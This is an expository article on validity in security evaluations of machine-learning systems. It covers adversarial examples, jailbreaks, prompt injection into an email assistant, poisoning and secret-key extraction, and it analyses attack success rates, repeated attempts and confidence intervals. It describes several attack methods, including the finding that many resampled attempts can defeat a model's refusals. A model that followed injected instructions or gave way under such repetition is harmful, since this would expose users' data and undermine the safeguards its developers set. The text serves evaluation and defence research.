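# Internal and external validity in security experiments on machine-learning systems

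## What these experiments test, and what validity means

In a security experiment on a machine-learning system, researchers attack the system and count how often the attack works, usually once with a defence in place and once without it. They use these counts to draw a conclusion about how secure the system is. Internal and external validity are two standards for judging that conclusion. Internal validity is the degree to which a study's design rules out other explanations of the measured difference. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for attacks, data, systems, times and settings that the researchers did not test. Social scientists developed both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed them.

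Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly disprove most papers proposing a defence against maliciously altered inputs, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

### The attacks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs of road signs, into categories. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same sign but the classifier returns a different one. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues set out the usual formal definition. Let x be the original input, D a measure of the difference between two inputs, and ε a small limit. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. For images, D is often the largest change to any single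 pixel. The change does not always have to be small. Someone who disguises a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

Language models, which generate text in reply to text, are open to other attacks. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a jailbreak, the user words the request so that the model answers anyway, perhaps by presenting it as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page, document or email, and an assistant that reads the text on a user's behalf follows the instruction as if the user had given it.

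In data poisoning, an attacker adds prepared examples to the data that a developer will use to train a model. The trained model then makes errors that the attacker wants, sometimes only when a particular trigger phrase appears in the input.

### Threat models and access

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and a count of successful attacks means little without one. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without it, either no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works, or a trivial one could, because an attacker who is free to change the model's internal parameters can defeat any defence. The threat model must specify the goal because for some attackers any error is enough, while the maker of a malicious program needs the model to classify that program as harmless.

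Researchers distinguish two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters. An attacker with black-box access doesn't know how the model works inside, but may be able to send it a limited number of queries, see the probabilities it assigns to each answer, or look at its training data. The sender of a malicious email is close to black-box access, since they normally see neither the parameters nor the assistant's reply, although they can buy a copy of the same assistant to practise on.

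Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883. The principle allows small secrets, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

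### Two measures and an invented experiment

Attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the attack reached, under a stated number of attempts per goal. Somebody or something has to decide whether a goal was reached, and that judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. For classifiers, researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within set limits. Written out for a classifier f and test inputs x with correct labels y:

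robust accuracy = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on every permitted alteration of each input. Researchers can estimate accuracy on ordinary inputs by averaging over a few hundred of them, but they cannot try every permitted alteration of even one photograph. Instead, they search for one that makes the model fail and count the input as safe if they find none. An incomplete search therefore makes robust accuracy look higher than it is and attack success look lower.

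Later sections will return to the following invented experiment. A company sells an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it and can send replies. Researchers write 200 injection tasks, each an incoming message with a hidden instruction, such as an order to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. They first try each task once with no protection, and the assistant carries out the hidden instruction in 80 of them, a success rate of 40%. They then switch on a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions and run the same 200 tasks again, and 8 succeed, or 4%. The company wants to announce that its filter stops nine injections in ten.

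### Four kinds of validity

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, written for people who study teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) framed internal validity as a question: "Did in fact the experimental treatments make a difference in this specific experimental instance?" For the email filter, this means whether switching it on brought the count down from 80 to 8, on these tasks and in this run. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

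They also listed eight classes of outside influence that a researcher could mistake for the effect of a treatment, and several have clear counterparts in machine learning. "History" covers events between the first measurement and the second, such as an unannounced update to the model behind the assistant. "Instrumentation" covers changes in the scorers, such as a new version of the judge. "Mortality" means that one group loses more subjects than the other. It would occur here if runs crashed more often with the filter on and the researchers dropped the crashed runs from the count.

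In 1979 Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell split internal and external validity into two kinds each, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell recount in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002). They separated statistical conclusion validity, the degree to which researchers can tell a measured difference apart from chance, from internal validity, and construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after, from external validity. For example, if a filter reduces successful injections by discarding most of the user's mail, the reduction may be real and caused by the filter, but a researcher would be wrong to call it a gain in "safety".

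König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, restated all four kinds for research on large general-purpose models. They write the effect of a change as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the recipe by which developers train the model, a is the change, ∅ is no change, y is the outcome and E is the average over random variation. The notation carries over to the email assistant if ψ stands for the whole set-up, a for the filter and y for the share of tasks that succeed. The estimate of τ is then 4% − 40%, or −36 percentage points. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether that estimate is reliable, and internal validity whether the filter caused the fall. External validity concerns the gap between τ for this set-up and τ for some other set-up ψ′. Construct validity concerns whether a and y stand for what the company says they stand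 for.

König and colleagues also give an example of poor construct validity from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract or detect private text in a model's training data. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so experimenters often take a finished model and train it further on the private text, passing over it several times, whereas the original training typically passes over its data once. Repeated passes increase leakage, and a model tends to forget text that appeared only once, early in training. These experiments measure a real effect but overstate how much a normally trained model leaks, so a developer who relied on them might give up performance for protection the model did not need.

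Shadish and colleagues insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. For example, the two runs of the email experiment may be good evidence that the filter lowered the count on these 200 tasks but poor evidence that it stops prompt injection. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction between evaluations that test whether one learning method is better than another and evaluations that try to predict what a model will do among the people and software around it. They note that social scientists discuss internal and external validity more often than machine-learning researchers do.

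### The dispute over priority

Campbell wrote in 1957 that if a researcher has to sacrifice one of the two original kinds of validity, internal and external, they should keep internal validity. Persson and Wallin quote the passage in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity* (2012). Campbell and Stanley later called internal validity the *sine qua non*, without which nobody can interpret an experiment. In *Social Experiments* (1994), Cook and Shadish report the reason for this priority: finding the limits of a relationship achieves nothing if the relationship later turns out not to be causal.

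Lee Cronbach attacked this ranking in 1982. He argued that an internally valid result, on Campbell's definition, shows only that a certain outcome followed a partly specified treatment, on one occasion and under conditions that nobody had fully listed. He called such statements "trivial, past-tense, and local". The people who use a study want to know what will happen elsewhere and later. Cronbach added that many policymakers tolerate more doubt about causation than scholars do, and care more about where a finding applies. Cook and Shadish report that Chelimsky offered evidence against this claim in 1987, at least for the federal level of government.

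In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) conceded part of the point. They replied that internal validity has a special place in experiments because experiments exist to test causes, but that Campbell and Stanley's famous phrase never applied to research in general. They added that readers had overlooked the end of the same passage, where Campbell and Stanley made generalisation to real classrooms an aim of research on teaching. Within an experiment, the dispute is in practice about how to spend the budget, since money spent on making the two conditions comparable cannot also pay for more sites or better measurements.

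Persson and Wallin reject the ranking for a different reason. They hold that researchers often cannot establish internal validity without knowing about the world outside the laboratory. In one of their examples, psychologists repeatedly found that people answering general-knowledge questions were more confident than their scores justified. When other psychologists drew the questions at random from a representative set, this overconfidence disappeared. The original finding was stable, but it may have come from a selection of unusually hard questions, and researchers could discover that only by comparing those questions with the ones people normally meet.

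Campbell's order makes sense for the email filter. If a model update caused the fall, the filter protects nobody, and testing it on other people's mail would waste effort. But Cronbach's complaint describes the customer's position exactly, since the customer is paying for protection against messages that nobody has written yet. Persson and Wallin's argument is also especially strong in security, because researchers cannot judge whether their own attack was strong without knowing something about what attackers elsewhere can do.

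### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A drug trial usually estimates an average over patients, who are not trying to make the drug fail. A security claim concerns the worst attacker the threat model allows, who studies the defence before choosing inputs. Carlini and colleagues use a small calculation to show how little ordinary sampling reveals about such an attacker. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may need only one failure.

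Robustness has been called a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. A single successful attack disproves the claim that nothing within the threat model gets through, but 192 failed attacks don't prove it. Cook and Shadish describe a similar problem with social programmes. When a trial finds no difference, the theory behind the programme may be wrong, the staff may have delivered it poorly, or the sample may have been too small to show the effect. Likewise, when an attack fails, the weakness may not exist, the attack may have been a poor one, or the researchers may have made too few attempts. This is why researchers are expected to use adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against the particular defence they are testing.

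Published papers disagree on whether this problem belongs under internal or external validity. *RAID* (2020) presents a detector for adversarial images and tests it on six well-known attacks. It lists the possibility that its results do not extend to other attacks as a threat to external validity. *Attack as Defense* (2021), on another detector, also classes its assumption that the attacker does not know the detector exists as external. *SecMLOps* (2026), which describes a framework for building security into machine-learning development, puts the selection and implementation of attacks under internal validity.

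From here on, the threat model determines whether a fault is internal or external. If the threat model allowed a stronger attack that the researchers did not run, the weakness of their attack is a rival explanation of the low success rate, and the fault is internal. If their attack was as strong as the threat model allowed but later attacks will be of a different kind, the fault is external. This stretches Campbell's definition a little, because the filter may have caused the fall on those 200 messages even if the messages were weak. But the company claims that the rate is low because the defence is strong, and weak messages would explain the low rate equally well.

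Researchers could use the rule to excuse a weak test by specifying a threat model in which the attacker does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues reject such threat models and consider surviving that attacker a bare minimum. *Attack as Defense* went further than its stated assumption by testing adaptive attacks separately.

### Other explanations of the 4%

The fall from 80 successes to 8 has at least six explanations that compete with the company's own.

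| What may have happened | How it would produce the result | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | The messages use stock phrases that the filter catches easily. An attacker who had studied the filter would have reworded them. | Internal |
| Indiscriminate blocking | The filter holds back most mail, harmless or not. | Construct |
| Judge error | The judge misses successes more often when the filter is on, for example because the filter changes the format of the logs. | Internal |
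| Changed model version | The provider updated the model between the two runs, and the new version ignores hidden instructions more often. | Internal |
| Leaked data | The filter's developers trained it on these 200 messages or close copies, so it recognises their wording. | Internal |
| Chance | The assistant's behaviour varies from run to run, and the second run happened to go well. | Statistical conclusion |

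These explanations are not equally plausible. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 72 tasks if the 200 tasks are independent. If the researchers made the tasks by rewording ten messages twenty times each, the effective sample size is much closer to ten, and chance is harder to rule out. A reader could also dispute a label in the last column. Cook and Shadish observe that critics attacked Campbell's broad types of validity but not his list of specific threats, probably because researchers have to rule out those threats in their daily work, however they are classified.

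If the researchers rule out all six, then the filter did cause the 36-point fall on these tasks, with this assistant, in that week. Other attackers may put the instruction in a calendar invitation or a picture, which the filter does not check. Other users may write in Polish, or work in a law firm where genuine messages often contain instructions to forward documents. The company may replace the model behind the assistant, and attackers may learn over the following months which phrases get through. Every message in the experiment carried an attack, but hardly any in an ordinary inbox do, so a filter that wrongly stops one harmless message in a hundred could do its users more harm than the attacks would. If the 4% success rate held, a sender who can write to 10,000 users for almost nothing would still succeed with about 400 of them.

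## What an attack success rate measures: goals, attempts and chance

The 4% figure for the email filter comes from 200 messages, each sent once, but the company's customers want to know roughly how likely a hidden instruction is to work against them. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity researchers want to know, and the estimate is the number the experiment produces. An estimate can mislead because the experiment measured the wrong estimand, or because chance made the estimate too high or too low.

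### From a number to an estimand

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Even if nobody disputes these percentages, a doctor who calls the new treatment superior is making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. Researchers who call one model safer than another because its attack success rate is lower make the same kind of claim and assumption, often without saying so.

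To define what a success rate estimates, they propose a probabilistic threat model (s, D, C). The success criterion s determines whether any given response to a request counts as the unwanted behaviour. They treat s as an ideal expert ruling, which the judge in an experiment only approximates. D is a distribution over the goals that attackers might pursue, and the test tasks are a sample from it. C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and method. Researchers also need an aggregation rule to combine the results of single attempts into one verdict per goal. The name "attack success rate" obscures this step, because a goal attacked hundreds of times still counts only once.

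For the email filter, s might be "the assistant carried out the hidden instruction", and D the range of instructions that criminals would want to plant. C would cover whether the sender knows about the filter and how many messages they can send. The company has specified only the 200 tasks, so its 4% could be an estimate of several different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates supports a conclusion about safety or the strength of an attack if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate) are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its estimand well, which depends on the judge and the choice of prompts. A statistical test can't fix a failure of the first condition. If a trial compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year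 survival on the old one, a larger sample would only estimate a meaningless difference more precisely.

Comparisons between types of harm often fail the first condition. A study may find that a model gives way more often on adult content than on crime, and conclude that it is weaker on adult content, without having matched the two sets of prompts for difficulty. The gap may then come from one set being harder than the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets came from real users' requests, because the two rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

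### One attempt against 392

Their main case concerns the number of attempts. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request so that the model complies. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG.

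Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG ran 500 search steps for each request, and then the experimenters generated and judged a single response. So Generation Exploitation's success rate estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and GCG's how often a single response does.

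The size of the advantage follows from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so a method that works once in a hundred attempts would appear to succeed almost every time. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore no evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search.

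They then reran Huang's experiment with 100 requests and 49 responses per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. The rate for "at least one of 49" rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At higher temperatures some requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average over single responses but not over 49 responses. A request that moves from 0% to 5% per response gains a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^49 ≈ 0.92), while one that falls from 60% to 40% is still almost certain to succeed at least once. The smaller 7B model did become noticeably more vulnerable per response as temperature rose, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

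This raises a doubt about elaborate jailbreaks in general. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request but sending the plain request, their baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and its success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88 (±0.04) on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that simple repetition can match or beat more sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new attack with K attempts to show that it beats K repetitions of the plain request.

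A temperature of 2.0 is extreme, and many services don't let users choose it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When they sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once, according to a judge model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. A cruder judge, which looked only for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, although some responses were incoherent. Repetition works at ordinary settings too, but its measured effect depends heavily on the judge, and each additional response gives the judge another chance to count a failure as a success.

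Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction with one that repeatedly rephrases it. On the model Vicuna-7B, the rephrasing attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the science-fiction attack only one. When both were allowed five, the science-fiction attack led by 50 percentage points. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because the researchers also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one.

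### Ten attempts at the email filter

Suppose the researchers now send each of the 200 messages ten times with the filter on, and count a task as a success if any of the ten attempts works. The new success rate depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, so it can't be calculated from the original 4% alone.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
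| 4% for every task | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 40% for 20 tasks, none for the other 180 | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for 8 tasks, none for the other 192 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The company's slogan also depends on this. One attempt succeeded on 40% of tasks without the filter and 4% with it. If every task had those same chances on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed on over 99% of tasks without the filter and 34% with it, a reduction of about two-thirds. If instead the same 80 tasks always succeeded without the filter and the same 8 always succeeded with it, the reduction would be nine-tenths after any number of attempts.

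Real systems seem to fall between the extremes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an email and office assistant built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that five kinds of injection succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts. If each attempt had had a 57% chance in every case, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. So the injections must have had almost no chance in a good share of the cases and succeeded at once in others.

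The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. An email filter may break the first assumption. If the filter has no randomness, it always treats the same text the same way, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing. Only a message that passes the filter has a new chance of succeeding against the assistant each time it is sent. An attacker who rewords the message after each failure breaks the second assumption and will probably succeed more often than the formula predicts.

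A total of 8 in 200 fits all three rows of the table, so researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the result of every attempt on every task, along with the settings and the model version. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the available logs weren't detailed enough to recompute the earlier results. They also found that papers often leave the exact definition of the success rate unclear and omit its calculation from the published code.

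Researchers can also use such records to estimate what more attempts would do without making them. Putting each task's measured success rate into the formula underestimates the danger. A task with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt will show no success in 100 attempts about 82% of the time. Its estimated risk is then zero, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

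Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the chances are distributed over all the tasks. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It follows that the share of tasks still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). If n attempts have already been made on each task, the forecast for a larger number N is

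success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% of the previously unbroken tasks unbroken. Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. When they used 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found another reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that scrambles letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on one attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

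*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law of this kind, and attributes some apparent changes in the curve to the limited size of the datasets. A more basic problem for the email filter is that under a Beta distribution no task has a success chance of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the filter blocks certain messages every time, the real curve will level off below 100% and the forecast will overestimate the attacker's success.

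### How far chance could move the result

Even with the estimand settled, 8 successes in 200 is only one draw. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth:

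standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. The standard error for the filter is 1.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 1.3% to 6.7%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation, which relies on averages of many independent observations following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many specialised tests are too small for it. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or Edwin Wilson's 1927 method, which gives about 2.0% to 7.7% for 8 in 200. The objection is especially important in security because defenders hope for rates close to zero, where the bell curve fits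 badly.

The standard error is no use when no attack succeeds, because with r = 0 it is zero, as if the researchers had proved that the system is perfectly secure. A better method is to calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the true rate at which all the attempts would still fail 5% of the time. For 0 successes in 200 independent attempts, the limit is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and at a true rate of 0.1%, a sender who reached 10,000 users would still succeed with about ten.

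All these intervals treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population. Miller makes this assumption explicit by imagining that the test questions came from an infinite pool. The researchers who wrote the 200 injection tasks didn't sample them from a population. The interval estimates how much the result might vary if they wrote 200 more in the same manner, but it doesn't cover attacks that a criminal writes differently.

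### Paired tasks, clustered tasks and random seeds

The researchers ran the same 200 tasks with and without the filter, so they can analyse the change on each task. They lose this advantage if they report only the two totals. Some messages are harder for the assistant to resist than others, but these differences largely cancel when both conditions use the same messages. Miller's formula implies that if two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, analysing paired differences halves the variance of the estimated difference without requiring more runs.

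Pairing matters little for a drop as large as 80 to 8, but it matters more when two results are close. Suppose a second filter lets 16 of the same 200 injections through. Treated as two separate totals, the results give a 4-point difference with an interval from about −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the filters might be equally good. But if the 8 injections that got past the first filter also got past the second, the filters differ on only 8 tasks, and the first does better on all of them. Equally good filters would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. With the same totals but no failures in common, the filters would differ on 24 tasks, split 16 to 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two systems.

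Tasks may also come in clusters, as in the case of ten messages reworded twenty times each. Versions of the same original will tend to succeed or fail together, and the clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of (sᵢ − r) within the cluster)²)

where sᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 otherwise. If all 8 successes came from versions of one original, the clustered standard error is 3.8 points instead of 1.4, almost as large as the rate itself. Miller found the same problem in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error, while on another reading test, RACE-H, it added only a tenth. Bowyer and colleagues add that the clustered formula is itself unreliable when there are few clusters, so ten originals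 would be too few to trust even the larger figure.

Researchers often skip such corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

Randomness inside the model also makes results vary. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, using random numbers that depend on a starting value called a seed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but the result is still only one random sample, and the run doesn't always repeat exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues got slightly different responses from settings that should have removed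 all randomness, possibly because of how the software split the model across several processors.

A better remedy is to run each task several times and average. Miller splits the variance of the final score into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Here K is the number of runs per task. In Miller's example, where scores are 0 or 1 and difficulty is spread evenly, using two runs per task instead of one removes a third of the total variance, and using four removes half. More runs can never remove more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, estimate the parts of the variance with a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty. Miller advises against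 lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variance between tasks.

If researchers run each task ten times and average the results, they get a more precise estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds than one run would give. If they instead count the attack on a task as successful when any run succeeds, they estimate the chance that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once. Both measures are legitimate, but readers can't tell which one a report gives if its only description is "we ran each task ten times".

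### Reporting the best of many attacks

Researchers commonly try many attacks and report the most successful. Suppose they test 20 injection templates on the same 200 tasks, and every template has a true success rate of 4%. Each should succeed about 8 times, but some will succeed more often by chance. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring template will have 13 or 14 successes on average, so the researchers would report a rate of nearly 7% for a template that is no better than the rest. With more templates, the reported rate would rise further.

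Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the template on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another. CAISI did this when its testers developed new attacks on a random subset of the assistant's tasks and tried them on held-out tasks. The same bias makes a defense look better than it is when defenders try 20 filters on 200 tasks and report the lowest attack success rate.

Reporting the best of many is also ambiguous. An attacker might use the single template that works best overall, or might try all 20 on every victim until one works. The second attacker will succeed at least as often, and perhaps far more often, because different templates may beat the filter on different tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the name "Top-1" for both approaches. The second attacker's higher rate is real, but it assumes a threat model that allows 20 attempts, so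 a fair comparison would allow the other side 20 attempts too.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Developers of large models face a harder version of the zero-success problem, because they may test a few thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from small tests that produced no failures. They extrapolate to a larger number of different requests, whereas Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts at the same requests.

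They start from the fact that a request the model refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability, p. If n requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ each receive one response, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each attempt. The total can be high even when every pᵢ is tiny, but a few dangerous requests often contribute most of it. Jones and colleagues therefore focus on the largest probabilities. They convert each pᵢ into a score, −log(−log pᵢ). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst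 request in 100,000 would be.

They tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation, and a smaller one sampled full responses. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would count as close if the true risk were 0.1% or 10%. A developer still learns more from such a forecast than from 900 refusals alone, which are compatible with no risk at all. In their tests of the single worst request, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates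 here because they lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. It takes 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, estimates the risk of a random 30%, and uses those estimates to predict how likely the worst paraphrase in a batch from the remaining 70% is to exceed a given danger level. Paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make this a fairly easy test.

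Both methods assume that future requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes in the kind of request, that their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model, and that their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. After a test with no successes, the makers of the email filter could use the same approach by running each of the 200 messages a few hundred times with the filter on and looking for small probabilities of success. They could then estimate the highest probability among 20,000 similar messages, provided that nobody sending them had studied the filter.

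## Comparing a defended system with a fair control

Researchers can't tell how much the email filter contributed unless they know what the success rate would have been without it, however precisely they measure the rate with it on. They estimate that rate by attacking a control, a system that lacks the defence but matches the defended system in everything else that affects the outcome. Any other difference that affects the outcome is a confounder, and the measured change in success rate will include its effect.

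### What has to stay the same

The email filter scans mail before a trained model reads it, so both conditions should use the same model version, user tasks, standing instructions to the assistant and decoding settings, such as temperature. When a defence changes how developers train the model, the control also needs the same training data, network and amount of computation.

The attacker should have the same budget in both conditions, but not necessarily the same messages. An attacker who faces the filter may use some attempts to reword messages, which is unnecessary without the filter. Carlini and colleagues add that anyone who tests a defence must stay within the limits of its threat model. If defenders claim that their system withstands only changes below a certain size, a larger change that fools the classifier is worth publishing but doesn't refute their claim.

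The researchers could fix the model version to rule out a model update between the two runs of the email experiment. If the provider doesn't allow that, they could run each task under both conditions back to back, in random order, so that an update halfway through would affect both conditions about equally.

Switching the filter off may also change more than the researchers intend. The filter might strip formatting from messages or alter the logs that the judge reads. To isolate the effect of its ability to recognise attacks, the researchers can leave it running but ignore its verdicts, so that every message gets through. A comparison with no filter is also useful because customers buy the whole filter, but it measures the combined effect of everything the filter does.

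### Model versions and quantisation

Keeping the model the same is difficult because providers release several dated versions, called snapshots, under a single name. To measure how much the choice of snapshot matters, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, gave models a secret key and an instruction to keep it confidential. They made 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, spread evenly over 16 types of attack, and counted an attempt as successful if the model printed the key.

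On one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.63% of the attack attempts succeeded, and on a later one 16.11% did. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 9 to 14 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. A company that tested a useless filter on the earlier snapshot and used the later one, unfiltered, as the control would have measured a 71% reduction in successful attacks. Success rates on other models varied less in absolute terms. They were 9.56% and 8.05% on the two GPT-4 snapshots, and between 0.10% and 1.01% on three snapshots of GPT-4o.

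Models that anyone can download also vary in how they are quantised. Quantisation saves memory by storing each of a model's parameters with fewer bits, which rounds the parameters and slightly changes the model's calculations. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on versions of CodeLlama 7B, a model for writing code, distributed through Ollama. The success rate was 18.21% for the unquantised version and 69.52% for the 2-bit version.

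A model's name and number of bits aren't enough to identify the system. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded in 15.49% of attempts against the Ollama version of CodeLlama and in 58.16% against a version from another distributor, TheBloke. Stronger quantisation also doesn't always make a model easier to attack. For Llama 2 7B from Ollama, the attack success rate was 6.14% without quantisation and 1.61% at 2 bits. Evertz and colleagues describe these results as illustrations rather than general effect sizes.

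A survey of published work found that missing model details were the most common fault. It recommends that researchers report the exact model version, the date and method of access, the quantisation level, the decoding settings and the prompt format. Reporting the version lets readers notice a mismatch between two conditions, but researchers still have to avoid the mismatch.

### How training settings distorted comparisons of image defences

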